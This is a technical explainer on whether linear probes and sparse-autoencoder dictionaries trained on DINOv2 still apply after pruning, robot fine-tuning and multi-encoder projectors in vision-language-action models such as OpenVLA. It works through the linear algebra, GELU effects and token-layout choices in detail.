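*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies published SAEs for Google's Gemma models to pruned versions of the same models. On the original Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance in the features unexplained. With half the weights removed, this rose to 2.4% with Wanda, a pruning method that takes into account how strongly each weight's input is active, and to 7.7% when the researchers removed the smallest weights.

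An SAE can therefore still work after a large change to a network's weights, but the number of changed weights poorly predicts how much worse the SAE will perform. In the worse case, the average number of active atoms also fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A TopK SAE would not show this sign of damage, because it normally keeps k atoms active however badly they fit.

The same SAE method started from a much higher error on Gemma 2 2B, leaving 26.7% of the variance unexplained before any pruning. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, the error rose only slightly, to 28.3%. Without the baseline, a reader might have attributed nearly all of that error to pruning.

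Pruning does not train a network for a new task, so these figures don't show how well a DINOv2 dictionary would work after robot training. Researchers have also trained SAEs on the language models inside VLAs, but they did so after robot training, so their results don't show whether a dictionary fitted beforehand would still work.

### Comparing the original and fine-tuned encoders

A researcher can test an old DINOv2 probe on OpenVLA without a robot or the language model. The test needs only one of the two vision encoders, which together have about 600 million parameters, according to *OpenVLA*. The researcher runs public DINOv2 and OpenVLA's copy on the same images, with the same preprocessing and numerical precision, and saves the patch features from layer 23 of each.

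Prismatic's DINOv2 is a good control because its features should be almost identical to the public model's. If they aren't, the researcher has probably used the wrong model version, layer or image normalisation, and should fix that before attributing any difference in OpenVLA to robot training.

The images should include some from the probe's original test set, which already has labels, and some from robot cameras. Without the test-set images, a probe that does badly on robot scenes could look as if fine-tuning had broken it. Labelled robot images let us compare the two encoders' accuracy on the scenes that matter in practice.

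The researcher can then apply the old probe, with the same w and b, to both sets of features. If its accuracy is about the same on both, the probe still works for that concept on those images. If accuracy falls, the researcher can first refit only b, which corrects a uniform shift in the scores. If that doesn't help, fitting a new probe on OpenVLA's features shows whether the concept is still linearly readable. An accurate new probe would mean that fine-tuning changed how the encoder represents the concept, while an inaccurate one would suggest that the information has become harder to read or has disappeared.

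For an SAE, the corresponding measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is a patch feature, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average feature. The researcher should compute this quantity separately for each encoder, using that encoder's own average. Recording which atoms are active for each patch also helps, because two encoders could have similar reconstruction errors even if the SAE represents the same cup with different atoms.

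If no probe or dictionary has been published for this size of DINOv2, the researcher first has to train one on the public model. The comparison then requires only one pass through each encoder.

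## What a shared MLP projector does to two concatenated streams

A researcher can apply a DINOv2 probe to the DINOv2 slice of the joined vector before it enters the projector, provided that fine-tuning hasn't changed the encoder too much. The projector's output has no such slice, because OpenVLA passes the whole joined vector through a single shared projector, and each of the 4,096 outputs can depend on all 2,176 inputs.

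The projector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates linear layers with a nonlinear function. A linear layer mixes the two encoders' features, and a researcher can often undo this mixing exactly. The nonlinear steps are harder to undo because they can make the effect of one encoder's features depend on the other's.

### Converting a probe through a linear projector

Suppose for now that the projector is a single linear layer. With u for a patch's DINOv2 vector and v for its SigLIP vector, the output is

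z = W_D u + W_S v

where z is the image token that enters the language model (not an SAE's sparse code, as before). The old probe w has 1,024 weights and z has 4,096 coordinates, so the probe doesn't fit. We need a new list of 4,096 weights, r, with r·z = w·u for every u and v. Since

r·z = (W_Dᵀr)·u + (W_Sᵀr)·v

r must satisfy W_Dᵀr = w, which reproduces the old weights on DINOv2's features, and W_Sᵀr = 0, which cancels SigLIP's contribution.

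Placed side by side, the two matrices form W = [W_D W_S], and the conditions become Wᵀr = (w, 0). A solution exists exactly when (w, 0) lies in the row space of W, meaning that some weighted sum of W's rows equals it. If W has full column rank (no column is a weighted sum of the others), the row space contains every vector with 2,176 entries, so every old probe has a converted version:

r = (W⁺)ᵀ(w, 0)

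Here W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of W. Since W⁺W is the identity matrix, r·z = (w, 0)·(u, v) = w·u. If the layer also adds a constant vector k, the researcher subtracts r·k from the probe's constant b.

Suppose each encoder outputs one number, p from the first and q from the second, and the projector outputs (p + q, q). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers p, so the converted probe is r = (1, −1). With p = 3 and q = 1, the output is (4, 1) and the probe's score is 4 − 1 = 3.

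If the projector outputs only p + q, no probe can recover p and q separately. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4, so a probe on the output can't tell them apart. The pseudo-inverse formula still returns r = ½, which scores both inputs as 2. A researcher should therefore check that Wᵀr equals (w, 0) before trusting a converted probe.

A projector can also preserve some of an encoder's concepts and lose others. Suppose the first encoder outputs two numbers, p₁ and p₂, and the projector outputs (p₁ + q, p₂), where q comes from the second encoder. A probe for p₂ then converts exactly, but a probe for p₁ doesn't convert at all. So even if a depth probe converts successfully, a probe for object boundaries may not.

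An SAE for DINOv2 can be converted under the same full-rank condition. The first 1,024 rows of W⁺ recover u from z, so multiplying the SAE's encoder weights by those rows gives an encoder that produces the old sparse codes from z. Each atom d becomes W_D d. The converted SAE reconstructs only DINOv2's share of the token, W_D u, and leaves out SigLIP's share, so its reconstruction error on the whole token would be very high even if the conversion were perfect.

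### How wide the output has to be

W can have full column rank only if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. OpenVLA meets this condition, with 4,096 outputs for 2,176 inputs. A matrix of that shape with random entries has full column rank with probability 1, although training could bring it close to losing rank.

Smaller language models have narrower tokens. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a width of 896 for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2 family, 1,536 for the next and 3,584 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The table shows what a linear projector could preserve of the output from OpenVLA's two encoders at each width, if the projector's weights have no special structure. The last two columns count the independent directions along which a probe for one encoder converts exactly.

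| Token width | Input directions lost | DINOv2 directions (of 1,024) | SigLIP directions (of 1,152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1,280 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 640 | 384 | 512 |
| 3,584 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,152 |

The top row contains zeros because an exact probe for DINOv2's features also has to cancel SigLIP's, even though 896 numbers can hold plenty of information about DINOv2. The condition W_Sᵀr = 0 consists of 1,152 equations, and r has only 896 entries, so in general the only solution is r = 0 and no DINOv2 probe converts exactly. If DINOv2 were the only encoder, a projector of this width would still lose 128 directions, but probes along the other 896 would convert exactly.

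At least three robot policies are in this position. *EdgeVLA* (2025) combines DINOv2 and SigLIP with the smallest Qwen2 model. MiniVLA, from Stanford AI Lab, keeps OpenVLA's vision encoders and replaces its language model with the smallest Qwen2.5. *VLA-Adapter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the same encoders and language model as MiniVLA, and lists the language model's width as 896.

These policies still work well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their policy from Prismatic models of two sizes and tested it on ten long simulated tasks. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the small language model and 95.2% with Llama 2 7B. On another 90 simulated tasks, Stanford AI Lab found similar success rates for MiniVLA (61.4%) and OpenVLA (62%). Before any robot training, the small model was worse than the large one at answering questions about pictures, and its accuracy at reading text was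 33.8%, compared with 42.7%. A language model with a fourteenth of the parameters would probably do worse at this whatever its width, so the gap is weak evidence about the projector.

A policy can succeed with a narrow projector because it needs only some of the information in the image. Training can use the 896 outputs for whatever helps to move the arm. A probe, however, may test for a concept that the robot doesn't need.

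### Noise and nearly parallel directions

Full column rank guarantees exact conversion only in exact arithmetic. Suppose a projector outputs (p + q, p + 1.01q). The matrix is invertible, and the converted probe for p is r = (101, −100). When p = 3 and q = 1, the output is (4, 4.01) and the score is 404 − 401 = 3, which equals p.

In OpenVLA's usual bfloat16 format, however, representable values near 4 are 0.03125 apart. Both outputs round to 4, so the probe returns 404 − 400 = 4. The rounding changes one output by a quarter of a per cent, but it changes the probe's score by a third.

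Independent errors of size σ in the coordinates of z produce an error of σ‖r‖ in the score, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, about 142 in the example. A matrix stretches different input directions by different factors, called its singular values, and r becomes long when the old probe depends on a direction that the projector has shrunk almost to nothing. Here the singular values are about 2 and 0.005. Their ratio, around 400, is called the condition number, and a matrix with a large condition number is called "badly conditioned".

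The condition number describes the worst case. A probe for p + q in the same example has r = (1, 0), with length 1, and rounding hardly affects it. A probe may still convert well through a badly conditioned projector, so it is worth computing ‖r‖ for each probe. In OpenVLA, r is not unique, because it has 4,096 entries and only 2,176 conditions to satisfy. The pseudo-inverse gives the shortest solution, which is least sensitive to errors of this kind.

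Training might produce nearly parallel directions when both encoders carry the same information. DINOv2 and SigLIP both encode depth, for example. The language model may benefit from information that a cup is close to the camera, but it makes little difference which encoder supplied it, so a projector that maps both depth signals to almost the same direction would work well. A depth probe retrained on the tokens would then do fine, but a converted DINOv2 depth probe would have to separate two signals that the projector had nearly merged. Whether OpenVLA's projector merges them this way depends on its trained weights.

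### Features that use only some of the directions

The conditions so far require r to give the right score for every possible pair of vectors u and v. Real features are less varied, and if they occupy only part of the 2,176-dimensional space, r needs to give the right score only in that part.

Suppose the projector outputs only p + q, and q equals 2p in every real image. The output is then always 3p, so a probe with weight ⅓ recovers p exactly. In general, the projector has to preserve only the directions spanned by features that occur. If the columns of a matrix Q span those features, W can lose rank as long as WQ has full column rank. A token of width 896 can preserve up to 896 such directions.

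However, the rescued probe no longer reads the first encoder alone. With p = 3 and q = 6, it correctly returns 3. If a researcher masks the second encoder by setting q to zero, the output falls to 3 and the probe returns 1, even though p is still 3. The probe relies on a correlation between the encoders, so it will also fail on unusual images where that correlation doesn't hold.

Sparsity may help too. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, review a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements. If at most K out of N concepts are active at once, a linear map to M numbers can preserve all of them with high probability provided that M exceeds roughly

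K log(N/K)

up to a constant factor. The 32,000-atom DINOv2 dictionary described earlier has 8 atoms active per token on average. If SigLIP had a similar dictionary, the two together would give N = 64,000 and K = 16, and the formula comes to about 133. A width of 896 is comfortably larger.

This calculation is encouraging, but it has gaps. The dictionary was trained on a smaller DINOv2 and leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained, which the formula doesn't cover. The guarantee holds for suitable maps, such as random ones, so it may not apply to the projector, whose weights aren't random. It also concerns recovery by a nonlinear search for the sparsest code that fits. Klindt and colleagues note that even ordinary SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery because their encoders are too simple.

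A linear probe on such a token would pick up interference from the other active concepts. If all 16 atoms were equally strong and their images pointed in random directions, the other 15 would typically disturb the probe's score by about √(15/896), or 13% of the atom's own signal. A probe with that much interference could still detect many concepts, but it would probably be too crude for fine differences in depth. So the zeros in the table rule out exact probes for a single encoder, but approximate ones could still be useful.

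### What GELU changes

Everything above still applies to the output of the first of the projector's three layers, before its GELU, because that output is the sum of a DINOv2 term, a SigLIP term and a constant. The layer also has 8,704 units for 2,176 inputs, more than enough to represent every input dimension. A researcher could convert a probe exactly at this point, using the first layer's weights as W.

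GELU then transforms every unit separately:

GELU(x) = x Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Large positive values pass almost unchanged, and large negative values become almost zero. The function isn't quite one-to-one: inputs of −0.2 and −1.63 both give about −0.084. One unit's output therefore doesn't always reveal its input, although the 8,704 units together may.

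A similar function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with exact zeros and makes the arithmetic simpler. Let p be 1 if DINOv2's features indicate that a patch is close to the camera and 0 if not, and let q be 1 if SigLIP's features indicate a cup. Consider two units:

| p (close) | q (cup) | h = ReLU(p + q − 1) | g = ReLU(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

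The unit h computes a logical AND, so it is active only for a close cup. That might be the signal a robot needs before closing its gripper. But h alone doesn't show whether a patch is close, because a close patch without a cup gives 0, the same as a distant patch.

A probe retrained on h alone could still look fairly successful. If all four combinations are equally common, predicting "close" only when h is 1 is right 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The improvement comes entirely from the patches with cups, so the probe would score even higher on a test set made up mostly of cups.

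When g is included, a linear probe with weights (0, 1) on (h, g) can again read p exactly. The AND unit doesn't prevent this as long as another unit carries p. But the two units together can't show whether a distant patch contains a cup, because the top two rows of the table have identical outputs. A nonlinear layer can mix the encoders irreversibly in some units and leave one encoder's concept perfectly readable in others.

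### Testing whether the fusion is additive

Can a researcher tell from the outside whether a projector combines the encoders like h, or just adds them? Take a function f of both encoders' features, two DINOv2 vectors u and u′, and two SigLIP vectors v and v′, and compute

I = f(u, v) − f(u′, v) − f(u, v′) + f(u′, v′)

If f is additive, so that f(u, v) = F(u) + G(v), each term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and I is zero. The converse also holds. If I is zero for every choice of vectors, we can fix u′ and v′ and rearrange:

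f(u, v) = f(u, v′) + f(u′, v) − f(u′, v′)

The right-hand side is the sum of a function of u alone, a function of v alone and a constant, so f is additive. For h, setting each input to 0 or 1 gives I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Replacing ReLU with GELU gives I = 0.68.

A single nonzero result, beyond rounding error, therefore proves that a function isn't additive, but any number of zeros can't rule out an interaction elsewhere. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this four-point difference to detect interactions between a model's inputs, and note that for small steps it approximates a mixed second derivative. With ReLU, very small steps usually miss the interaction, because the function is linear everywhere except at its bend. Comparing clearly different images avoids this problem.

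The test is easy to run on OpenVLA because its input has six channels, three for DINOv2 and three for SigLIP. A researcher can give each encoder either photograph A or photograph B, which produces all four combinations at any patch position. The projector processes each patch separately, so attention between patches does not affect the result.

The mismatched combinations are unnatural because both encoders always received the same scene in training. Some units may respond to "close according to DINOv2, empty table according to SigLIP" in ways that never matter in practice. The test can prove that the projector isn't additive, but the size of I on mismatched photographs may be a poor guide to how large the interaction is when both encoders receive the same photograph.

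To measure how much of the output is additive, a researcher could borrow a method from Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*. Their models take text and images, but the mathematics is the same for two vision encoders. They run the model on all N² pairings of N texts with N images. The best additive approximation for a given pair, in squared error over all the pairings, is

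(average for this text) + (average for this image) − (overall average)

and whatever is left over is interaction. For a projector, 500 photographs would need only 500 passes through each encoder. At one patch position, the 250,000 pairings would cost the projector about as much as 1,000 ordinary images.

The results in that study show that a network that can use interactions between text and image features may not use them. On artificial data where the answer depended on a product of text and image features, replacing a neural network's outputs with their additive approximation cut its accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, whose designers balanced the questions so that neither text nor image alone is enough, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on seven tasks without this balancing, Hessel and Lee found that the additive approximation often did nearly as well as the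 full model, even when the full model beat a linear one.

So Prismatic's gains from adding DINOv2 to SigLIP don't show that its projector computes anything like h. A purely additive projector would also give the language model both sets of features, and the language model could combine them in its own nonlinear layers.

Some probes on z can also still work when z contains an interaction. In the example with two units, the token (h, g) fails the test, but the score (0, 1)·(h, g) passes. A DINOv2 probe needs only its score to pass. If the researcher kept photograph A in DINOv2's channels and swapped only SigLIP's photograph, an exact converted probe would give the same score every time.

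### What happens to a dictionary atom

A linear projector maps a DINOv2 atom d to the fixed direction W_D d, whatever else is in the image. With an MLP there is no fixed direction. Increasing the atom's activation by a small amount s changes the token by approximately

s J_D(u, v) d

where J_D(u, v) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the projector's outputs with respect to DINOv2's features. For OpenVLA's three layers it is

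J_D = W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ W₁D

Here W₁D is the DINOv2 part of the first layer, W₂ and W₃ are the later layers, and S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices of GELU's slope at each unit. The slope is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and close to 1 for strongly positive ones. Each first-layer unit's input is a sum over both encoders, so changing SigLIP's features changes the slopes and therefore the direction in which the same atom moves the token.

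The units h and g show this if p can take values between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5 in a patch without a cup (q = 0), a small increase in p changes g but leaves h at zero, so the atom for "close" points along (0, 1). In a patch with a cup (q = 1), both units respond, and the atom points along (1, 1). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, so a researcher who computed the atom's direction from images of empty tables would find that it has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the atom's direction in images of cups.

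Yet the probe with weights (0, 1) gives the same answer in both patches. The atom's direction has moved, but only at right angles to the probe's weights. In general a linear probe r on the projector's output reads w·u exactly, up to a constant, if

J_D(u, v)ᵀr = w and J_S(u, v)ᵀr = 0

at every input, where J_S is the Jacobian for SigLIP's features. These are the conditions for the linear projector again, with the difference that a single r now has to satisfy them for every Jacobian at once. A probe can survive the projector even if no atom has a stable direction after it. The dictionary has more to lose, because its reconstruction depends on the whole direction of each atom, and a probe depends only on one component.

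Atoms would also move in a VLM with a single encoder and the same kind of projector, because the slopes depend partly on DINOv2's own features. A second encoder adds another source of variation, which a researcher can't detect by studying DINOv2 alone.

The MLPs inside transformer language models pose the same difficulty. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) finds no fixed connections between features before and after such an MLP, only linear approximations that hold for local changes. It therefore trains a "transcoder", an SAE-like model that predicts the MLP's output from its input through a sparse code. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and encourages a sparse Jacobian between their codes so that each input atom affects few output atoms. Either method could in principle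 work on a VLM's projector, but both involve training new dictionaries, so neither would show that an old DINOv2 dictionary carries over.

The Jacobian also describes the projector only locally. A strongly active atom can push many units across GELU's bend, and the Jacobian at the starting point then predicts the change poorly. Measuring an atom's full effect in a given patch requires running the projector with and without the atom and subtracting the outputs.

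### What the trained weights decide

Since each nonlinear layer can destroy information, it might seem that three layers must ruin an exact DINOv2 probe. They don't have to. Because Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1, GELU has a convenient property:

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x

Two units, one receiving x and the other −x, can therefore carry any number through a GELU without loss. Carrying all 1,024 DINOv2 coordinates this way takes 2,048 units, fewer than the 8,704 at the first GELU of OpenVLA's projector or the 4,096 at its second. The last layer could subtract one unit's output from the other's in each pair and write the original coordinates into 1,024 of its outputs. The old probe would then work on those outputs with its weights unchanged, even if the remaining units transformed SigLIP's features in some other way.

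Training is very unlikely to find this solution, since nothing in the loss favours it, but it shows that the architecture allows an exact probe after the projector. The architecture also allows the first layer to multiply every DINOv2 feature by zero, after which no probe could recover them. We therefore can't tell from the layers and widths alone whether a projector preserves or scrambles the DINOv2 features.

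A projector that reduces the 2,176 concatenated features to 896 dimensions must map some different inputs to the same output, because no continuous function, linear or not, can map every vector in a 2,176-dimensional region to a different vector in 896 dimensions. All 1,024 DINOv2 coordinates can be recovered from the output only if the real features vary in a limited enough way. A single concept could still be preserved exactly, however freely the features vary, if training dedicated one of the 896 output dimensions to it.

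OpenVLA's weights are public, so a researcher can check what its projector preserves. The singular values of the first layer's 8,704 by 2,176 matrix show how well that layer preserves each direction before GELU, and an ordinary computer can calculate them from the weights alone. After the first GELU, preservation also depends on the images, because GELU's slope varies with its input. The researcher can therefore compute the full 4,096 by 2,176 Jacobian at patches from real robot scenes. If it has full column rank at a patch, the projector distinguishes all sufficiently small changes to either encoder's features there. The projector could still map two very different patches to the same token, and a linear probe could still fail if the Jacobian varies a lot from patch to patch.

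## Sequence appending and interleaving

OpenVLA's projector mixes DINOv2 and SigLIP features because it turns both vectors for a patch into a single token. A designer can instead give each encoder its own tokens, so that the features mix only in the language model. This makes a single-encoder probe much easier to convert for use at the language model's input, but it doubles the number of image tokens.

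### Two layouts of the same length

Suppose encoders A and B each produce n tokens. Sequence appending puts all of one encoder's tokens before the other's:

A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ

Sequence interleaving alternates them patch by patch:

A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂, …, Aₙ, Bₙ

Appending and interleaving both produce 2n tokens when each encoder outputs n. Two encoders with 16 by 16 grids therefore produce 512 image tokens, compared with 256 under channel concatenation. Appending also works when the grids differ, whereas strict interleaving needs one token from each encoder for every patch. *MouSi* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2024) appends tokens from encoders that produce from 196 to 4,096 patches.

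Interleaving puts the two tokens for a patch side by side, while appending puts them 256 positions apart. This could matter because language models use the distance between tokens, but an experiment in MouSi suggests that exact positions aren't very important for image tokens. When Fan and colleagues gave all of CLIP's tokens the same position number, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 63.4 to 64.2. CLIP's features already encode where each patch is, which probably explains the result. However, using one position number per row of patches lowered the average to 56.7.

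### What 512 tokens cost

In a causal language model such as Llama 2, each attention layer compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens. A sequence of 256 tokens requires 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 comparisons, and a sequence of 512 requires 131,328, almost four times as many.

The total cost only doubles, because most of the work is elsewhere. Llama 2 7B has about 6.5 billion weights in its 32 layers and uses each of them once per token. A pair costs 2 × 4,096 multiplications per layer, half to compare the tokens and half to compute the weighted average. For the image tokens alone, this gives:

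| Multiplications, in trillions | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between pairs | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| Weight matrices | 1.66 | 3.32 |
| Total | 1.67 | 3.35 |

Attention between pairs of tokens rises from about 0.5% to 1% of the total. The model also stores two vectors per token in every layer for processing later tokens, and in bfloat16 this memory grows from about 134 to 268 megabytes. Both increases are the same whether the tokens are appended or interleaved.

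Appending lengthens the sequence with every encoder, which Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify in *Eagle* as the method's main difficulty. Their encoders supply 1,024 tokens each, so three of them fill 3,072 positions. Even at that length, attention between pairs of tokens would be only about 6% of the multiplications in a model like Llama 2 7B. Putting three times as many tokens through the weight matrices takes more computation.

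### CLIP's blind spots

An early interleaved model came out of a search for images that CLIP confuses. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of photographs that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 encodes quite differently (below 0.6). They picked 150 of these "CLIP-blind" pairs and wrote a simple question about each image, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. In the resulting benchmark, MMVP, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, but most of the VLMs did worse than guessing on the pairs.

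Tong and colleagues first tried to fix LLaVA by adding the two encoders' features together before the projector:

αu + (1 − α)v

where u is CLIP's vector for a patch, v is DINOv2's, and α sets the proportions. With 75% DINOv2, MMVP accuracy rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. This kind of sum is also the worst case for probes, because neither encoder's features can be computed from it.

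They then gave each encoder its own projector and interleaved the resulting tokens in their original spatial order:

| Model | Image tokens | MMVP (%) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 224 pixels | 256 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| LLaVA, 336 pixels | 576 | 6.0 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA, interleaved, 224 pixels | 512 | 16.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 336 pixels | 576 | 24.7 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, interleaved, 224 pixels | 512 | 28.0 | 82.7 |

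The 336-pixel LLaVA has more image tokens than the interleaved model but scored only 6.0%, so a longer sequence alone doesn't explain the gain. With LLaVA-1.5, the improvement was 5 extra pairs out of 150, which could easily be chance, and instruction following got slightly worse.

MMVP also favours DINOv2 by construction, because every pair is one that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't. Even so, another encoder scored higher in *BRAVE* (Kar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2024), which trained VLMs that differed only in their vision encoder. EVA-CLIP, which was trained to predict CLIP's own features at masked patches, scored 27.3% on MMVP, compared with 22.0% for DINOv2 and 15.3% for CLIP.

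Tong and colleagues released an interleaved version of LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, which is more interesting for work on probes than its scores are. Their experiments used the "large" DINOv2 with 14-pixel patches, the size that OpenVLA uses.

### LEO interleaves within tiles

*LEO* (Nasr Azadani, Riddell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to images cut into tiles. Two encoders process each tile, a separate projector maps each encoder's features to the language model's width, and LEO then interleaves the two sets of tokens. Each tile takes up 512 positions in the sequence, and the tiles follow one another. Nasr Azadani and colleagues call this "post-adaptation" fusion because it combines the encoders' features only after projection.

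The experiments varied layout and projectors one at a time. They first compared layouts, using a shared projector for all of them, and then compared shared with separate projectors, keeping the tokens interleaved. Comparing LEO directly with OpenVLA would change both at once.

### Layout and projectors are separate choices

A projector processes one vector at a time, so sharing its weights between two encoders doesn't mix their features. Sending A₁ and then B₁ through it produces two tokens, each computed from one encoder's output. OpenVLA mixes the features because it joins the two encoders' vectors into one before projecting.

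Conversely, separate projectors don't guarantee separate features. If a model adds the outputs of two linear projectors, each token is

W_D u + W_S v

with u now standing for DINOv2's vector and v for SigLIP's. This is exactly what one linear projector produces from the joined vector. To keep every token traceable to one encoder, the model has to put the projectors' outputs in different positions.

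MouSi falls between the two projector designs. In its main version, each encoder has its own first projector layer, and all encoders share the second. The model then appends the complete sequences, so each token still comes from one encoder.

A more complete separation comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Perception Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs with Training-Free Fusion*. Their method, VisionFuse, takes several finished VLMs built on the same language model and keeps each one's image preprocessing, encoder and projector. It appends their image tokens and processes them with a language model whose weights combine those of the originals:

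θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)]

Here θ₀ are the weights of the original language model, θ₁ and θ₂ are those of the two VLMs' language models, and λ is a scaling factor. Since VisionFuse involves no further training, a probe fitted on one VLM's image tokens at the language model's input gives the same scores in the fused model without conversion. Each token can be traced to a VLM, but not always to a single encoder, because one of the VLMs that Chen and colleagues use, Mini-Gemini, combines two encoders before producing its tokens.

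Shi, Liu and colleagues classify BRAVE as an appending design, although its language model never receives the appended sequence. BRAVE uses linear layers to map the features of five encoders to a common width of 1,408, then joins them into a sequence of 1,223 vectors. A 12-layer transformer uses 160 learned vectors, called "queries", to collect information from the whole sequence. The language model receives only the 160 resulting outputs, each of which can draw on all five encoders and the text prompt.

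A researcher can therefore trace BRAVE's features to one encoder before this transformer but not after it. A DINOv2 probe should convert well before the transformer, because the layer there is linear and maps DINOv2's 1,024 coordinates to 1,408, which leaves room to preserve all of them. The probe must come from DINOv2's second-to-last layer, because Kar and colleagues remove the last layer.

### Converting a probe through one projector

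When DINOv2 has its own tokens and its own linear projector W_D, the converted probe r has to satisfy only

W_Dᵀr = w

where w is the old probe. With OpenVLA's joined vectors, r also had to cancel SigLIP's contribution. That second condition disappears here because the token doesn't contain any.

The difference is largest for small language models. The table counts the directions along which a probe for one encoder converts exactly, assuming linear projectors with no special structure and the encoder sizes used in OpenVLA:

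| Token width | DINOv2, joined with SigLIP | DINOv2, own tokens | SigLIP, joined with DINOv2 | SigLIP, own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 0 | 896 | 0 | 896 |
| 1,536 | 384 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,152 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,152 | 1,152 |

At a width of 896, no DINOv2 probe converts exactly to the joined token, while a probe converts exactly to a separate token if it lies within an 896-dimensional subspace of DINOv2's 1,024 dimensions. A typical DINOv2 probe lies partly outside that subspace, so it still converts only approximately. Separate tokens do better partly because each patch gets two of them, for a total of 1,792 numbers instead of 896.

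If the projector is an MLP, no single matrix converts every probe, as in OpenVLA. But the projector's output for a DINOv2 token depends only on DINOv2's features, so a researcher could study the projector without running SigLIP.

Even with separate projectors, a concept that an encoder represents may be lost in projection. During training, the DINOv2 projector might learn to discard information that the language model can get just as easily from SigLIP's tokens.

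To shorten the sequence, MouSi can also join the vectors of several neighbouring patches from the same encoder and turn them into one token. A probe for one patch then has to cancel out the other patches' contributions. The segmentation model SAM has vectors with 1,280 coordinates, so joining four patches gives 5,120 inputs, which a token with 4,096 coordinates can't fully preserve. The token still comes only from SAM, but a probe for a single patch may not convert to work on it.

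### Which tokens can mix in the language model

Appending and interleaving produce the same input tokens in different orders. The order starts to matter in the first attention layer.

In a causal language model, each layer computes the vector at position i from the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to i. If those vectors contain no information from later positions, the new vector doesn't either. This holds at every layer, so information never moves from later positions to earlier ones, however deep the model is.

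| Layout and attention | Image tokens that can affect Aᵢ | Image tokens that can affect Bᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Appended, causal | A₁ to Aᵢ | A₁ to Aₙ, B₁ to Bᵢ |
| Interleaved, causal | A₁ to Aᵢ, B₁ to Bᵢ₋₁ | A₁ to Aᵢ, B₁ to Bᵢ |
| Either layout, bidirectional | all | all |

If a model appends SigLIP's tokens after DINOv2's, the DINOv2 tokens contain no SigLIP information at any layer, while the SigLIP tokens can receive information from every DINOv2 token, starting in the first layer.

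With interleaving, only the first token is certain to remain unaffected by the other encoder. The second DINOv2 token follows a SigLIP token, which may already encode much of the scene because SigLIP's self-attention has mixed information across the whole image.

Some language models use bidirectional attention, in which tokens also receive information from later positions. The encoder half of FlanT5, the language model in BRAVE, works this way. If such a model received separate DINOv2 and SigLIP tokens, the two sets could exchange information from the first layer, whether they were appended or interleaved.

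Appending also loses its advantage if a model does it separately for each tile or camera. The sequence would then hold the first view's DINOv2 tokens, then its SigLIP tokens, then the same for the second view, so the second view's DINOv2 tokens could pick up SigLIP information from the first. To avoid this, the model would have to place the DINOv2 tokens of all views before any SigLIP tokens.

### A probe at layer 0 and at layer 10

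At the language model's input (layer 0), a converted DINOv2 probe works equally well in both layouts, as long as the researcher applies it to the DINOv2 tokens, which are the first 256 image tokens with appending and every other image token with interleaving. Bidirectional attention makes no difference there because none of the language model's attention layers has run yet.

By layer 10 the vector has changed. Each layer of a model like Llama 2 adds an update to the vector it receives, so the DINOv2 token z has become z + Δ, where Δ is the sum of the updates from ten layers. The converted probe's score is

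r·(z + Δ) = r·z + r·Δ

The old score r·z is still part of the total, but nothing in the architecture keeps r·Δ small or constant. If r·Δ is nearly constant across patches, adjusting the probe's constant b is enough. Otherwise the researcher has to fit a new probe at layer 10.

The layout determines how to interpret that new probe. In a causal model with DINOv2's tokens first, a depth probe that works on those tokens at layer 10 must be using depth information from DINOv2 or from text that comes before the image. If the probe is applied to SigLIP's tokens in that layout, or if the tokens are interleaved, the information may come from either encoder. The same is true at any image position if the model uses bidirectional attention.

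A researcher can check the appended case by giving SigLIP a different photograph and keeping DINOv2's the same. The DINOv2 tokens at layer 10 should not change, apart from rounding error. If they do, the model isn't using the assumed order or attention mask. In an interleaved model, the same swap measures how much the probe's score depends on SigLIP.

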